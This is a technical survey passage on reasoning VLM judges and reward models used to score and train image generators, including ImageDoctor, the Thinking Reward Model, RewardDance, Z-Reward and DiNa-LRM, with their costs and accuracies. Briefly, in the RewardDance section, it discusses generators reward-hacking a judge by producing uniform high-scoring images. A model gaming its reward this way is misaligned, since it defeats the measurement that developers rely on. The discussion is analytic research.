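If the model that criticizes an image also gives the final score, the score can exaggerate what the loop achieved. Suppose that 100 portraits have a six-fingered hand and the critic detects only 50 of them. The editor repairs 20 of those 50, and the undetected portraits are never edited. If the same model then does the final check, it misses those portraits again and counts a drop from 50 defective portraits to 30, or 40%. The actual drop is from 100 to 80, or 20%.

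Using a different model for the final score reduces the problem. Jaiswal and colleagues did this in their main tests, using a weaker Gemini model in the loop than in the ConceptMix evaluation. When they tried stronger critics, the loop solved the most prompts with Gemini Pro (74.0%), but Gemini Pro was also the final judge. With GPT-5 as the critic, the loop solved 72.3%, compared with 69.7% for the usual critic. GPT-5 wasn't the final judge, so a better critic probably does help. People who compared 150 pairs of images preferred the loop's result to the best separate image 58.7% of the time, which is better evidence than either score.

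*CRAFTER* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both critic and final judge in one of its two tests. Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B in both roles on two benchmarks, then evaluated again with Google's Gemma 4 to check for bias. A second model only helps if it makes different mistakes, but all ten VLMs in MissingBench-Verified often reported parts that weren't there.

LEDGE's count of regressions has a similar gap because it leaves out damage that GenEval doesn't check for. If the editor adds a missing dog but also gives its owner a sixth finger, GenEval counts the edit as a repair.

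## Reasoning judges as rewards in online training: ImageDoctor and the Thinking Reward Model

Online reinforcement learning changes the image generator itself, whereas a repair loop only corrects one image at a time. During training, the judge may have to score hundreds of images per step, so its speed matters as well as its accuracy. ImageDoctor and the Thinking Reward Model both write an analysis before scoring, and researchers have used each to train image generators.

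### ImageDoctor marks flaws before it scores

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built their judge, ImageDoctor, on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Given an image and its prompt, it first writes the coordinates of boxes around suspected flaws. It then discusses what it found and scores the image from 0 to 1 on plausibility, agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. A small additional network uses the image features and the judge's output to draw two heatmaps, one of the pixels that look implausible and one of those that don't match the prompt.

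ImageDoctor draws a box around a region but is not given a crop of it, so it gets no closer view. In training, it received every image at 512 by 512 pixels. At that size, an 84-pixel hand from a 1024-pixel portrait is 42 pixels across and takes up about two visual tokens.

The training data come from RichHF-18K, which has about 16,000 training images. 27 annotators scored the dataset's images on the same four qualities and marked the flaws they saw. The judge first learned to predict the scores directly, then learned from worked examples to write boxes and reasons. To make these examples, software turned the annotators' marks into boxes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasoning. Gemini was given the human scores and the marked places but was told to write as if it had only the image. Its reasoning therefore justifies a known score and may not describe how anyone would find the flaw.

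The last training stage used GRPO, with rewards for accurate scores, accurate heatmaps and well-placed boxes. The boxes were supposed to cover all the marked flaws, include little of the unflawed area around them and not overlap. If an image had no marked flaws, the judge got the full box reward for drawing no boxes and none for drawing any, which discouraged it from inventing flaws.

On the RichHF test images, ImageDoctor's scores had an average Pearson correlation (PLCC) of 0.741 with human scores. An earlier model, also called RichHF, was trained on the same data but without written reasoning. Its published average was 0.586, although Guo and colleagues measured 0.638 when they ran it. Most of the improvement was in scoring how well images matched their prompts. For plausibility, the score most closely related to visible defects, the correlation rose only from 0.704 in their run of RichHF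 to 0.727.

The written reasoning contributed little to this accuracy. The trained judge still had an average PLCC of 0.729 when it skipped the reasoning, and Guo and colleagues suggest this faster mode for uses such as rewards.

### Rewards for single pixels

Ordinary GRPO gives each image one advantage, which applies equally to a good face and a malformed hand. Guo and colleagues used the heatmaps to give each pixel its own advantage, in a method they call DenseFlow-GRPO:

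$$A_i(h,w) = \frac{D_i(h,w) - \text{mean}_j\, D_j(h,w)}{\text{std}_j\, D_j(h,w)}, \qquad D_i(h,w) = R_i + P_i(h,w)$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of image $i$ and $P_i(h,w)$ is the reward for the pixel at height $h$ and width $w$. The mean and standard deviation are over the images in the group, at that same position.

Suppose the judge gives all four portraits from the earlier example a score of 0.8, but its heatmap marks the sixth finger in image D. If the pixel reward is −0.6 on that finger and 0 everywhere else, the combined rewards at the finger's position are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The advantages there are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. At every other position the four rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group because it uses only the overall scores, which are all the same.

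However, the method compares pixels at the same position, and the other three portraits may have a sleeve or a wall there. Training then encourages the sleeve and the wall, which have nothing to do with fingers. The result also depends on how accurate the heatmaps are. For images with marked flaws, the heatmap of implausible pixels correlated with the annotators' marks at 0.571, but the heatmap of mismatches with the prompt correlated at only 0.225. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to annotators disagreeing about where a mismatch is.

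They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,300 iterations with different rewards and scored the results with three automatic measures. PickScore, one of the rewards, is a small model trained on human choices between images.

| Training reward | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| RichHF scores | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
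| ImageDoctor scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

ImageDoctor's scores were slightly better rewards than PickScore, and adding the heatmaps brought a larger gain. The abstract reports a 10% improvement over scalar rewards, which matches the rise in ImageReward from 1.002 to 1.100. But ImageReward can be negative, so a percentage change in it means little, and UnifiedReward rose by only 2%. These measures also don't count defects, and the evidence that the heatmaps removed malformed parts is a selection of example images.

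The table also shows that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts its value as a reward. PickScore's average PLCC on the RichHF test was 0.172, far below RichHF's, yet training with PickScore led to higher ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores than training with RichHF. PickScore and ImageReward both learned from human preferences between whole images, so ImageReward may favour a generator trained on PickScore.

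### The Thinking Reward Model writes a checklist for each image

*Think Before You Score* introduces the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B. TRM scores generated and edited images, one at a time. For a generated image, it writes a checklist, typically of 8 to 14 points, about agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and technical quality. It answers each point with 0 or 1, summarizes the answers and gives a score from 0 to 10.

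RubricRL writes its checklist from the prompt alone, but TRM also uses the image. TRM's instructions also require points on technical quality, including anatomy where relevant, so it can check the hands in a portrait even if the prompt never mentioned them. Its training data include cases from HandEval and other images with malformed bodies, but TRM still has to detect a sixth finger from a single view of the whole image. Each image gets its own checklist, so two portraits in the same GRPO group may get different scores partly because TRM checked different things.

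TRM first learned from about 48,000 worked examples, 20,000 for image generation and 28,000 for editing. A larger model wrote the checklists, answers and scores, and human experts reviewed them. This taught TRM to score images one at a time, but not to distinguish between two images of similar quality, so a second stage used about 4,000 pairs in which one image was known to be better.

#### Learning from pairs without pushing scores apart

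A reward based on the Bradley-Terry model, which would seem natural for these pairs, always increases as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the order is already right. In a trial, the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of the others kept falling. A judge trained this way would be a poor reward for a generator, because it would give all good images nearly the same top score.

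PD-GRPO, which replaced it, stops increasing the reward once the gap between the two images' scores is large enough. TRM evaluates each image of a pair eight times, without seeing the other image. An evaluation of the better image gets a reward of 1 if its score is more than a margin $m$ above the worse image's average, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, an evaluation of the worse image gets 1 if its score is more than $m$ below the better image's average. For generated images, $m$ is 0.05, on scores converted to a fixed scale.

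With four evaluations per image instead of eight, the rewards might look like this:

| Image | Scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.80, 0.78, 0.60, 0.82 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Worse | 0.68, 0.66, 0.80, 0.66 | 0.70 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

Training discourages only the two evaluations that got the order wrong, the 0.60 and the 0.80 in the third position. Raising the 0.82 to 1.00 would not increase the reward.

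#### Accuracy and ties

The next table shows the percentage of pairs on two benchmarks for which TRM preferred the same generated image as people. The main results exclude pairs that the judge scored equally, while the other columns give half credit for them.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, no ties | GenAI-Bench, half credit | Multimodal RewardBench 2, no ties | Multimodal RewardBench 2, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
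| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 58.9 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| TRM after worked examples | 70.1 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| TRM after training on pairs | 71.2 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 63.9 |

The worked examples produced most of the improvement. Training on pairs added 0.7 and 1.1 points when ties count. Ties fell from 40.9% of pairs for the untrained model to 12.2% for the finished TRM on GenAI-Bench, and from 56.6% to 20.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Having fewer ties helps in online training, where ties waste computation.

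*Think Before You Score* does not compare TRM with a version trained on the same data to give only a score, so it is unknown how much the reasoning contributes. HPSv3, which predicts human preference without written reasoning, offers a rough comparison. It scored 70.8% on GenAI-Bench and 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Its continuous scores should rarely tie, so it is fairer to compare them with TRM's half-credit results, which are 2.4 points lower on GenAI-Bench and 3.7 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

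Training on pairs raised TRM's accuracy in judging edited images from 67.8% to 71.3% on EditReward-ERB and from 53.0% to 58.2% on the editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.9% and 74.9% on these, so TRM came close to it only on EditReward-ERB.

#### What the generators gained

TRM then served as the only reward for training three generators with Flow-GRPO, at 24 images per prompt. Each entry shows the score before and after training.

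| Generator | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 85.1 → 86.6 | 74.9 → 80.7 | 75.6 → 81.4 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 83.8 → 85.3 | 70.8 → 77.6 | 74.8 → 81.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 84.2 → 86.2 | 72.9 → 78.0 | 72.8 → 76.2 |

All three generators improved on every benchmark. Any reasonable reward would probably have produced part of this improvement. AlphaGRPO, an earlier method that trains BAGEL with a reward split into separate checks, reached 77.7 on TIIF's short prompts, a gain about half as large as TRM's. These benchmarks mainly test whether a generator follows its prompt, so they don't show whether it now makes fewer malformed hands.

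Training with TRM also improved five image editors on nearly every measure. BAGEL's score on ImgEdit rose from 3.37 to 3.91. SenseNova-U1.5, a stronger editor, rose from 4.30 to 4.52 with TRM. It did almost as well with EditScore, reaching 4.51, although EditScore is the less accurate judge (65.2% on EditReward-ERB, against 71.3% for TRM). TRM's clearest advantages here were its size, with one-eighth as many parameters as EditScore, and the spread of its scores. After 300 training steps, the standard deviation of the scores within a group had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and by 50.5% with EditScore, so TRM's scores still separated the images more clearly.

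### The cost of 1,152 judgments

If a training step uses 48 prompts and makes 24 images for each, the judge has to score 1,152 images before the generator can complete one update. The following estimates assume that an image takes 1,024 visual tokens and a crop takes 256. They also assume the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning without crops, or 800 tokens over four turns with three crops.

| Judge | Model turns | Visual tokens read | Tokens written |
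|---|---|---|---|
| Score from one output token | 1,152 | 1.18 million | 1,152 |
| Reasoning, then a score | 1,152 | 1.18 million | 576,000 |
| Reasoning with three crops | 4,608 | 2.06 million | 921,600 |
| Reasoning, comparing all pairs | 13,248 | 27.1 million | 6.6 million |

Comparing all pairs takes 276 judgments per prompt, 11.5 times as many as scoring each image singly. Judging each pair in both orders would double that number, but using a single order can be misleading. In a test reported in *Think Before You Score*, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice in 54.7% of pairs when the images swapped places. So many judgments make pairwise comparison impractical for groups of this size unless the developer compares only some of the pairs.

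Written tokens usually take longer to process than tokens read, because a model can read many at once but has to write them one after another. But the time does not rise in proportion to the number of tokens. Defake-o3, the detector of AI-generated images described earlier, was tested in three versions on the same eight graphics processors. At their measured speeds, 1,152 images would take 108 seconds without reasoning, 140 seconds with reasoning in text and 443 seconds with zooming. Reasoning added 30% to the time, and zooming more than tripled it, probably in part because each crop interrupts the model and starts another turn.

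Reward models that don't write any reasoning can be faster still. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that HPSv3 takes 89 milliseconds per image. At that speed, one processor scoring the images one by one would need about 103 seconds for the whole step. DiT-Reward can score the generator's compressed output before it is converted to pixels, which takes 54 milliseconds and at most 16.1 gigabytes of memory. Starting from pixels, it needs 154 milliseconds and up to 27.2 gigabytes. A judge that crops could not use this shortcut directly, since it needs a picture to enlarge.

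### Batching and asynchronous judging

Processing many images together uses a graphics processor much more efficiently, especially while a judge is writing its reasoning. Q-Insight, which reasons in text before rating photographs, took 0.69 seconds per image in the Q-DeepSight tests but only 0.047 seconds in the Zoom-IQA tests, which used faster serving software that processes many requests at once. This suggests how large the effect can be, although differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. TRM's server also saves time by processing the instructions, which are the same for every image, only once and storing the result.

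A developer can also run the judge on separate processors while the generator is still making images. Let $K$ be the number of batches, $t_g$ the time to generate one and $t_r$ the time to judge it. *Think Before You Score* compares doing the two in turn with overlapping them:

$$T_{\text{in turn}} = K(t_g + t_r), \qquad T_{\text{overlapped}} = t_g + t_r + (K-1)\max(t_g, t_r)$$

Suppose each of the 48 prompts is one batch and takes 5 seconds to generate. At Defake-o3's speeds, judging a batch takes 2.9 seconds with reasoning in text and 9.2 seconds with zooming. Overlapping generation and judging cuts the total time with the text judge from 379 to 243 seconds, barely more than the 240 seconds of generation alone. With the zooming judge, the total falls from 682 to 447 seconds, but the generator's processors are idle for much of that time.

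The formula doesn't account for the other work those separate processors could do. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StageBreaker*, training video generators on six graphics processors with two reasoning judges, VR-Thinker and UnifiedReward-Flex. They first used all six processors for generation, then for judging, then for updating the generator. Judging and updating together took 63 to 75% of each step. When they instead reserved two processors for the judge and left four for the generator, training ran at only 71 to 78% of its earlier speed, even though judging now overlapped with generation.

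The generator's four processors were idle for 13% of each step, waiting for the last scores, and the judge's two were idle for 64% of it. On average, 1.8 of the six processors were idle. Asynchronous judging can therefore slow training when it takes processors away from the generator.

Peng and colleagues reduced the waiting by starting the update before the scores arrive. In GRPO, the judge's score affects the update only through the advantage, which multiplies a quantity that depends on the generator and its image. The generator's processors can compute this quantity first and multiply it by the advantage later. GRPO also limits the size of each update, and the limit depends on the advantage's sign, so the system computes one version of the quantity for each sign. Storing both versions takes little extra memory because training changes only a small set of added weights.

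They also removed a repeated calculation from the update and gave the judge's processors other work, including converting the videos to pixels and running part of the update. The judge could then score the videos in one large batch instead of one by one as they arrived. With all these changes, training ran 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as the original arrangement in the main tests, and up to 1.41 times as fast in others. Each step had only 12 videos, and videos take much longer to generate than images, so a slow judge could easily take up a larger share of the step in image training.

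### Sending only doubtful cases to the slow judge

Another way to save time is to score every image with a fast judge and send only the doubtful ones to a slower judge that zooms. If 15% of the 1,152 images were doubtful, the zooming judge would examine 173 of them. At Defake-o3's speeds, the two judges together would take about 174 seconds instead of 443.

The nearest tested example is SpatialCritic, the judge in *Getting Space Right*. It breaks the prompt into single claims, such as that a palm tree is closer to the camera than an umbrella, and calls tools only for the claims it is unsure about. In training, it earned 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and −1.5 for an invalid one. Correct verdicts also lost a little for excess text:

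$$-\min\left(\alpha \max(0,\, n - n_0),\, \kappa\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the judge wrote, $n_0$ is the number allowed without penalty, $\alpha$ is the penalty for each further token and $\kappa$ is the maximum penalty. The allowance avoids a problem seen in VisionThink, where GRPO can turn even a tiny penalty into a large advantage. Two correct responses within the allowance receive the same reward, whether or not they use a tool. SpatialCritic still runs its 8-billion-parameter VLM on every image, so it makes fewer tool calls but the same number of judgments.

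The main difficulty with defects is that a judge may be confident when it is wrong. Qwen 3.5 Flash answered that a missing part was "clearly visible" in about half of the edited photographs in MissingBench-Verified. A fast judge that is confident a six-fingered hand is sound would never send the image to the slow judge. Using both judges within one group can also distort training. If the slow judge tends to give lower scores, the images sent to it get lower advantages even when they are sound. Sending whole groups to the slow judge, such as those in which the fast judge's scores nearly tie, would avoid this.

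### Whether better judging yields better generators

Comparing PickScore with RichHF, and TRM with EditScore, shows that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better generator. But there is good evidence that the choice of judge matters for structural defects. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with three common rewards: the HPS preference score, the Grounding DINO object check, and ORM, a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether the image matches the prompt.

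Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measures. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With each reward, and with HPS and Grounding DINO combined, the generator still made bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and bodies that merged with other objects.

This is not surprising, because training on these rewards does little to discourage malformed limbs. On the 202 pairs of defect-free and defective images described earlier, with half credit for ties, HPS scored the defect-free image higher 53% of the time and the aesthetic score only 42%. ImageReward, the best of the eight existing rewards, reached 68%.

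ArtifactReward, the graded defect reward from Hong and colleagues described earlier, reached 80% on these pairs. It takes little compute to run because it writes no reasoning. The table shows how adding it affected realism in the WISE benchmark for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
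| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Training the larger generator with HPS or Grounding DINO alone made its images less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than before training in every case. But it lowered the aesthetic score whenever HPS was one of the rewards, probably because the colours became less vivid.

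GPT-4o gave these realism scores, but with a plain prompt it missed most defective images in the ArtifactLens tests. The gains may therefore reflect more natural colours as well as better anatomy. On a second benchmark, which uses other AI judges, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised perceived quality from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to both HPS and Grounding DINO raised it only from 0.448 to 0.449.

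### No generator trained against a judge that zooms

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have trained an image generator online with rewards from a judge that crops and enlarges parts of each image. ImageDoctor draws boxes but doesn't enlarge what's inside them, and TRM scores the whole image. VR-Thinker, one of the judges in the *StageBreaker* tests, requests more frames of a video rather than enlarged regions.

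SpatialCritic, a tool-using judge that has been used to train image generators, comes closest. Its tools locate, count and outline objects and estimate their depth and orientation. The work was motivated by the finding that generators trained with simpler rewards, based on the rules of benchmarks such as GenEval, kept improving on those benchmarks but eventually became worse than the original generator on other prompts. Training with SpatialCritic's rewards raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 78.4 to 83.9 and that of BAGEL from 83.2 to 86.5. These gains don't come from the judge alone, because the training also moved gradually from simple to complex spatial prompts. They also concern where objects are and which way they face, and a generator could improve at both but still draw hands with the wrong number of fingers.

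## Training with reasoning and scoring without it: RewardDance and Z-Reward

Writing out its reasoning slows a judge each time it scores an image, but it may need to do this only during training. If written explanations teach a model which features matter, its scores may stay good after it stops writing them. A developer can also use distillation, in which a slow judge scores many images and a faster model learns to reproduce the scores. The resulting judge reads the image once and gives a score immediately.

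### A reward from the word "yes"

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, built such a judge at ByteDance. It receives a prompt, a reference image, a new image and an instruction that lists criteria such as correct objects and correct text. The instruction asks whether the new image is better than the reference. The reward is the probability that the VLM gives to "yes" as its next token:

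$$r = P(\text{yes} \mid x_1, x_2, y, i)$$

Here $x_1$ is the reference, $x_2$ is the new image, $y$ is the prompt and $i$ is the instruction.

To get this probability, the VLM first gives every possible token a raw score. It then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose it compares three new portraits with the same reference, and only "yes" and "no" have a noticeable probability:

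| New portrait | Raw score for "yes" | Raw score for "no" | Reward | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fingers | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.18 | No |
| One slightly bent finger | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.45 | No |
| Normal hand | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Yes |

For the first portrait, the reward is $e^{1.0} / (e^{1.0} + e^{2.5}) \approx 0.18$. A judge that output only its more likely answer would give the first two portraits the same score.

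The judge's training data also include reasons for each answer, written by a stronger VLM. The reasons come before the answer in some examples and after it in others. When the judge trains a generator, Wu and colleagues use the answer-first format and need only the probability of "yes". A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so reasons that follow an answer can't affect that answer. They can help only by having changed the model's weights during training.

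Adding the reasons to the judge's training raised the alignment score of Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's image generator, from 81.6 to 83.6 out of 100. People determine this score by checking whether each image shows the key elements of its prompt. *RewardDance* doesn't compare scoring with and without reasoning during the generator's training, so it is unclear whether leaving out the reasoning reduces accuracy.

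The generator learns through ReFL, which calculates how small changes to the image would change the reward and passes this gradient back through the generator. Written reasoning complicates the calculation, because a gradient can't pass through the choice of a word. Scoring from a single token avoids this problem and is also faster.

The choice of reference images also matters. Before training, the generator produces up to 16 images for each prompt, and the judge ranks them by comparing pairs. Using the best two of 16 as references gave an alignment score of 83.6, while using the worst two gave 80.6.

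### Larger judges and more varied rewards

Wu and colleagues trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent and the alignment scores of two generators trained with that judge.

| Judge size | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on other datasets | FLUX.1 Dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
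| 2 billion | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Seedream improved with every increase in judge size, but FLUX got most of its gain with the 2-billion-parameter judge. The 4-billion judge was less accurate than the 2-billion one on familiar data, yet training with it produced a much better Seedream. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar datasets is the better guide to how well a judge works as a reward. It is still an incomplete guide, since the 4-billion and 8-billion judges were equally accurate on those datasets but their Seedream results differed by two points.

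RewardDance also tracks how much the rewards varied over each 1,000 training steps. The variation almost disappeared late in training with small judges but stayed large with the 26-billion-parameter judge. Wu and colleagues treat low variation as a sign of reward hacking, because a generator that has learned to exploit the judge may produce similar, high-scoring images for every prompt. They claim that large judges solve this problem.

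Low variation can also mean that the generator has really improved. When nearly every image beats its reference, the rewards have less room to vary, because a probability that averages 0.95 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.22, while one that averages 0.5 can reach 0.5. High variation doesn't rule out hacking, since a trick may work for only some prompts. The human alignment scores are better evidence that large judges help, although they measure agreement with the prompt and don't count malformed hands.

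### What the written reasons contribute

Reasons from a stronger VLM add a lot of text to a judge's training, and any additional text about the images might have helped. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, tested this with a judge of edited images based on Qwen3-VL-8B. The model has one output for a score and another for a written critique, and both use the same internal representation of the images. Training minimizes

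$$L = 0.3\,L_{\text{rank}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is large when the scores contradict human preferences and $L_{\text{text}}$ is large when the model predicts the critique poorly. GPT-5 wrote the critiques for 200,000 training examples. When the judge is in use, only the score output runs.

The table compares judges trained with different texts. The first two columns of results give accuracy in percent. The last shows how much OmniGen2, an image editor, improved on GEdit-Bench's 10-point scale when trained with each judge.

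| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Editor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 | +0.82 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 | +0.89 |
| Critiques assigned to the wrong images | 68.3 | 59.2 | +0.49 |
| Critiques written without the human score | 84.0 | 68.2 | not tested |
| Critiques written to justify the human score | 85.1 | 69.3 | +1.00 |

Critiques of the wrong images made the judge worse than no text, so the content of the text matters. But neutral captions, which don't evaluate anything, gave about half of the gain in accuracy, so part of the benefit comes from learning to describe the images. The editor's results are less certain. Yang and colleagues repeated the training only for the full method. They did so three times, and the average gain was 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

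This judge works with images of about 200,000 pixels, or a 448-pixel square. Shrinking a 1024-pixel square image to that size reduces a hand 84 pixels across to 37 pixels, slightly more than the width of one visual token in Qwen3-VL. Critiques can teach the judge what a malformed hand looks like, but they can't recover the detail lost when fingers blur together at this size.

### Z-Reward and a distribution over scores

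*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of Qwen3.5. A teacher with 27 billion parameters reasons before scoring, and a student with 9 billion learns to give the same scores without reasoning. Both score agreement with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility separately.

The training scores come from people who rated images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, using a guide with at least 15 example images for each main score level. The example images alone would use about 307,000 visual tokens, too many to include with every judgment, so the teacher has to learn the scale during training.

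For each criterion, the teacher writes an analysis and then assigns a probability $q(s)$ to every score $s$. The expected score is

$$\mu = \sum_s s\,q(s)$$

Suppose the teacher rates three portraits for physical plausibility, with only whole-number scores for simplicity:

| Portrait | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |
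| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 5 | 3.8 |

For portrait A, the expected score is 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.8. If the teacher wrote only its most likely score, A and B would tie at 4, and GRPO would not favor B even though B's expected score is higher.

Portrait C might have a sixth finger partly hidden behind a sleeve. The teacher splits its probability between a low score, for a badly malformed hand, and a high score, for an excellent one. A written score of 5 would not show that uncertainty. The full distribution is needed to distinguish C from A, which probably has a minor flaw, because both have an expected score of 3.8.

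The student therefore learns the full distribution. Its training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $q_T$ and its own $q_S$:

$$D = \sum_s q_T(s) \log \frac{q_T(s)}{q_S(s)}$$

This penalty is zero only when the two distributions match. A student that gave A's distribution to C would get the expected score right but still receive a large penalty. However, a generator trained with the student receives only the expected score, not the distribution.

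### How close the student comes to the teacher

The teacher learns through a version of GRPO that rewards expected scores close to the human ones and score gaps close to the human gap between two images made from the same prompt. If people give the images 4 and 3, a gap of 1 earns more than a gap of 3. Further terms directly adjust the probabilities of the scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these terms can occasionally make the score depend less on the written reasoning.

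The table shows how often each judge preferred the same image as people did, and how closely its scores correlated with theirs (PLCC). All results come from the developers' own test set.

| Judge | Reasons before scoring | Preference accuracy | PLCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, ordinary fine-tuning | No | 81.4% | 0.646 |
| 27B, RewardDance method | No | 84.3% | 0.667 |
| 27B, ordinary GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 0.720 |
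| 27B, Z-Reward teacher | Yes | 89.6% | 0.762 |
| 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | No | 74.6% | 0.530 |
| 9B, RewardDance method | No | 78.2% | 0.518 |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% | 0.634 |
| 9B, Z-Reward student | No | 88.6% | 0.739 |

The student came within one percentage point of the teacher and beat the model of its own size that reasons before every score, so learning from a better judge helped more than writing out reasons. In another experiment, the small model wrote its own reasoning and learned from the teacher's assessment of each token, but it reached only 83.1%.

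These results don't show how much of the student's accuracy comes from the teacher's reasoning, because the teacher is also three times as large as the student. The paper doesn't include a student distilled from a 27-billion-parameter judge that scores without reasoning, which would separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

*Z-Reward* reports speed only as the number of tokens written. The student writes one token per score, while the small models that reason write about 750. For the training step with 1,152 images described earlier, scoring one criterion would take 1,152 written tokens instead of about 864,000, though the time would fall by a smaller factor.

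Jin and colleagues then trained an image generator by passing gradients back through the student, as in ReFL. Professional annotators compared images from before and after training on 400 prompts. The percentage of prompts on which they preferred the new image was 41.3 points higher than the percentage on which they preferred the old one. Without ties, the new image would have won about 71% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the student is a useful reward, but it doesn't show that the student trains a better generator than other judges do, because the annotators compared the generator only with the version from before this training.

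### Scoring inside the diffusion model

Even a judge that writes one token usually needs a finished picture. The reward model DiNa-LRM, like the DiT-Reward model mentioned earlier, instead scores the latent, which is the generator's compressed output. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built DiNa-LRM from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It converts that model's internal features into a score.

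Diffusion models learn from images with added noise, so DiNa-LRM also learns preferences from noisy latents. Noise hides the differences between two images, and the training allows for this by making the predicted preference less certain:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, $t$ is the noise level from 0 to 1, and $\Phi$ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the probability that A is preferred is almost 100% without noise, 73% at a noise level of 0.4 and 64% at 0.7. Letting the uncertainty grow with the noise level, rather than keeping it fixed, raised average accuracy on four preference datasets from 70.7% to 71.5%.

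DiNa-LRM was cheaper than HPSv3, which uses a VLM, but less accurate:

| Measure | HPSv3 | DiNa-LRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference accuracy | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| Average accuracy with three noise levels | | 72.5% |
| Peak memory in one ReFL step | 100% | 49% |
| Computation for the reward | 100% | 29% |
| Computation for the optimization phase | 100% | 54% |

Resource use is given relative to HPSv3 for one image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Over 150 training steps, DiNa-LRM also raised PickScore, which wasn't part of the reward, faster than HPSv3 did.

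Liu and colleagues warn that a reward calculated from latents may give too little weight to some defects visible in the pixels. Longer training sometimes led the generator to add unrequested objects or drift in style.

### Can a student learn what the teacher saw in a crop?

The Z-Reward teacher reasons about the same whole image that the student receives, without zooming in. The student's success is therefore little evidence of whether a fast judge could reproduce the scores of a judge that zooms.

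Suppose a zooming teacher gives portraits an expected score of 4.5 if the hands are normal and 2.0 if they have six fingers. One portrait in ten has six fingers, but the hands are so small that the student can't tell the two groups apart. The student minimizes its average divergence by mixing the teacher's distributions, so every portrait gets an expected score of 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.25. In a GRPO group, all the portraits would tie. More training data from the teacher wouldn't help, because the student would still lack the information to separate them.

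In practice, some of the detail usually reaches the student. Wei, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this detail a model can learn to use in *Zooming without Zooming*. They cut out regions covering less than a tenth of an image, had large VLMs write questions and answers from these crops alone, and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. Qwen3-VL-8B then learned to answer the questions from the whole image, with a box drawn around the relevant region during training but not afterwards.

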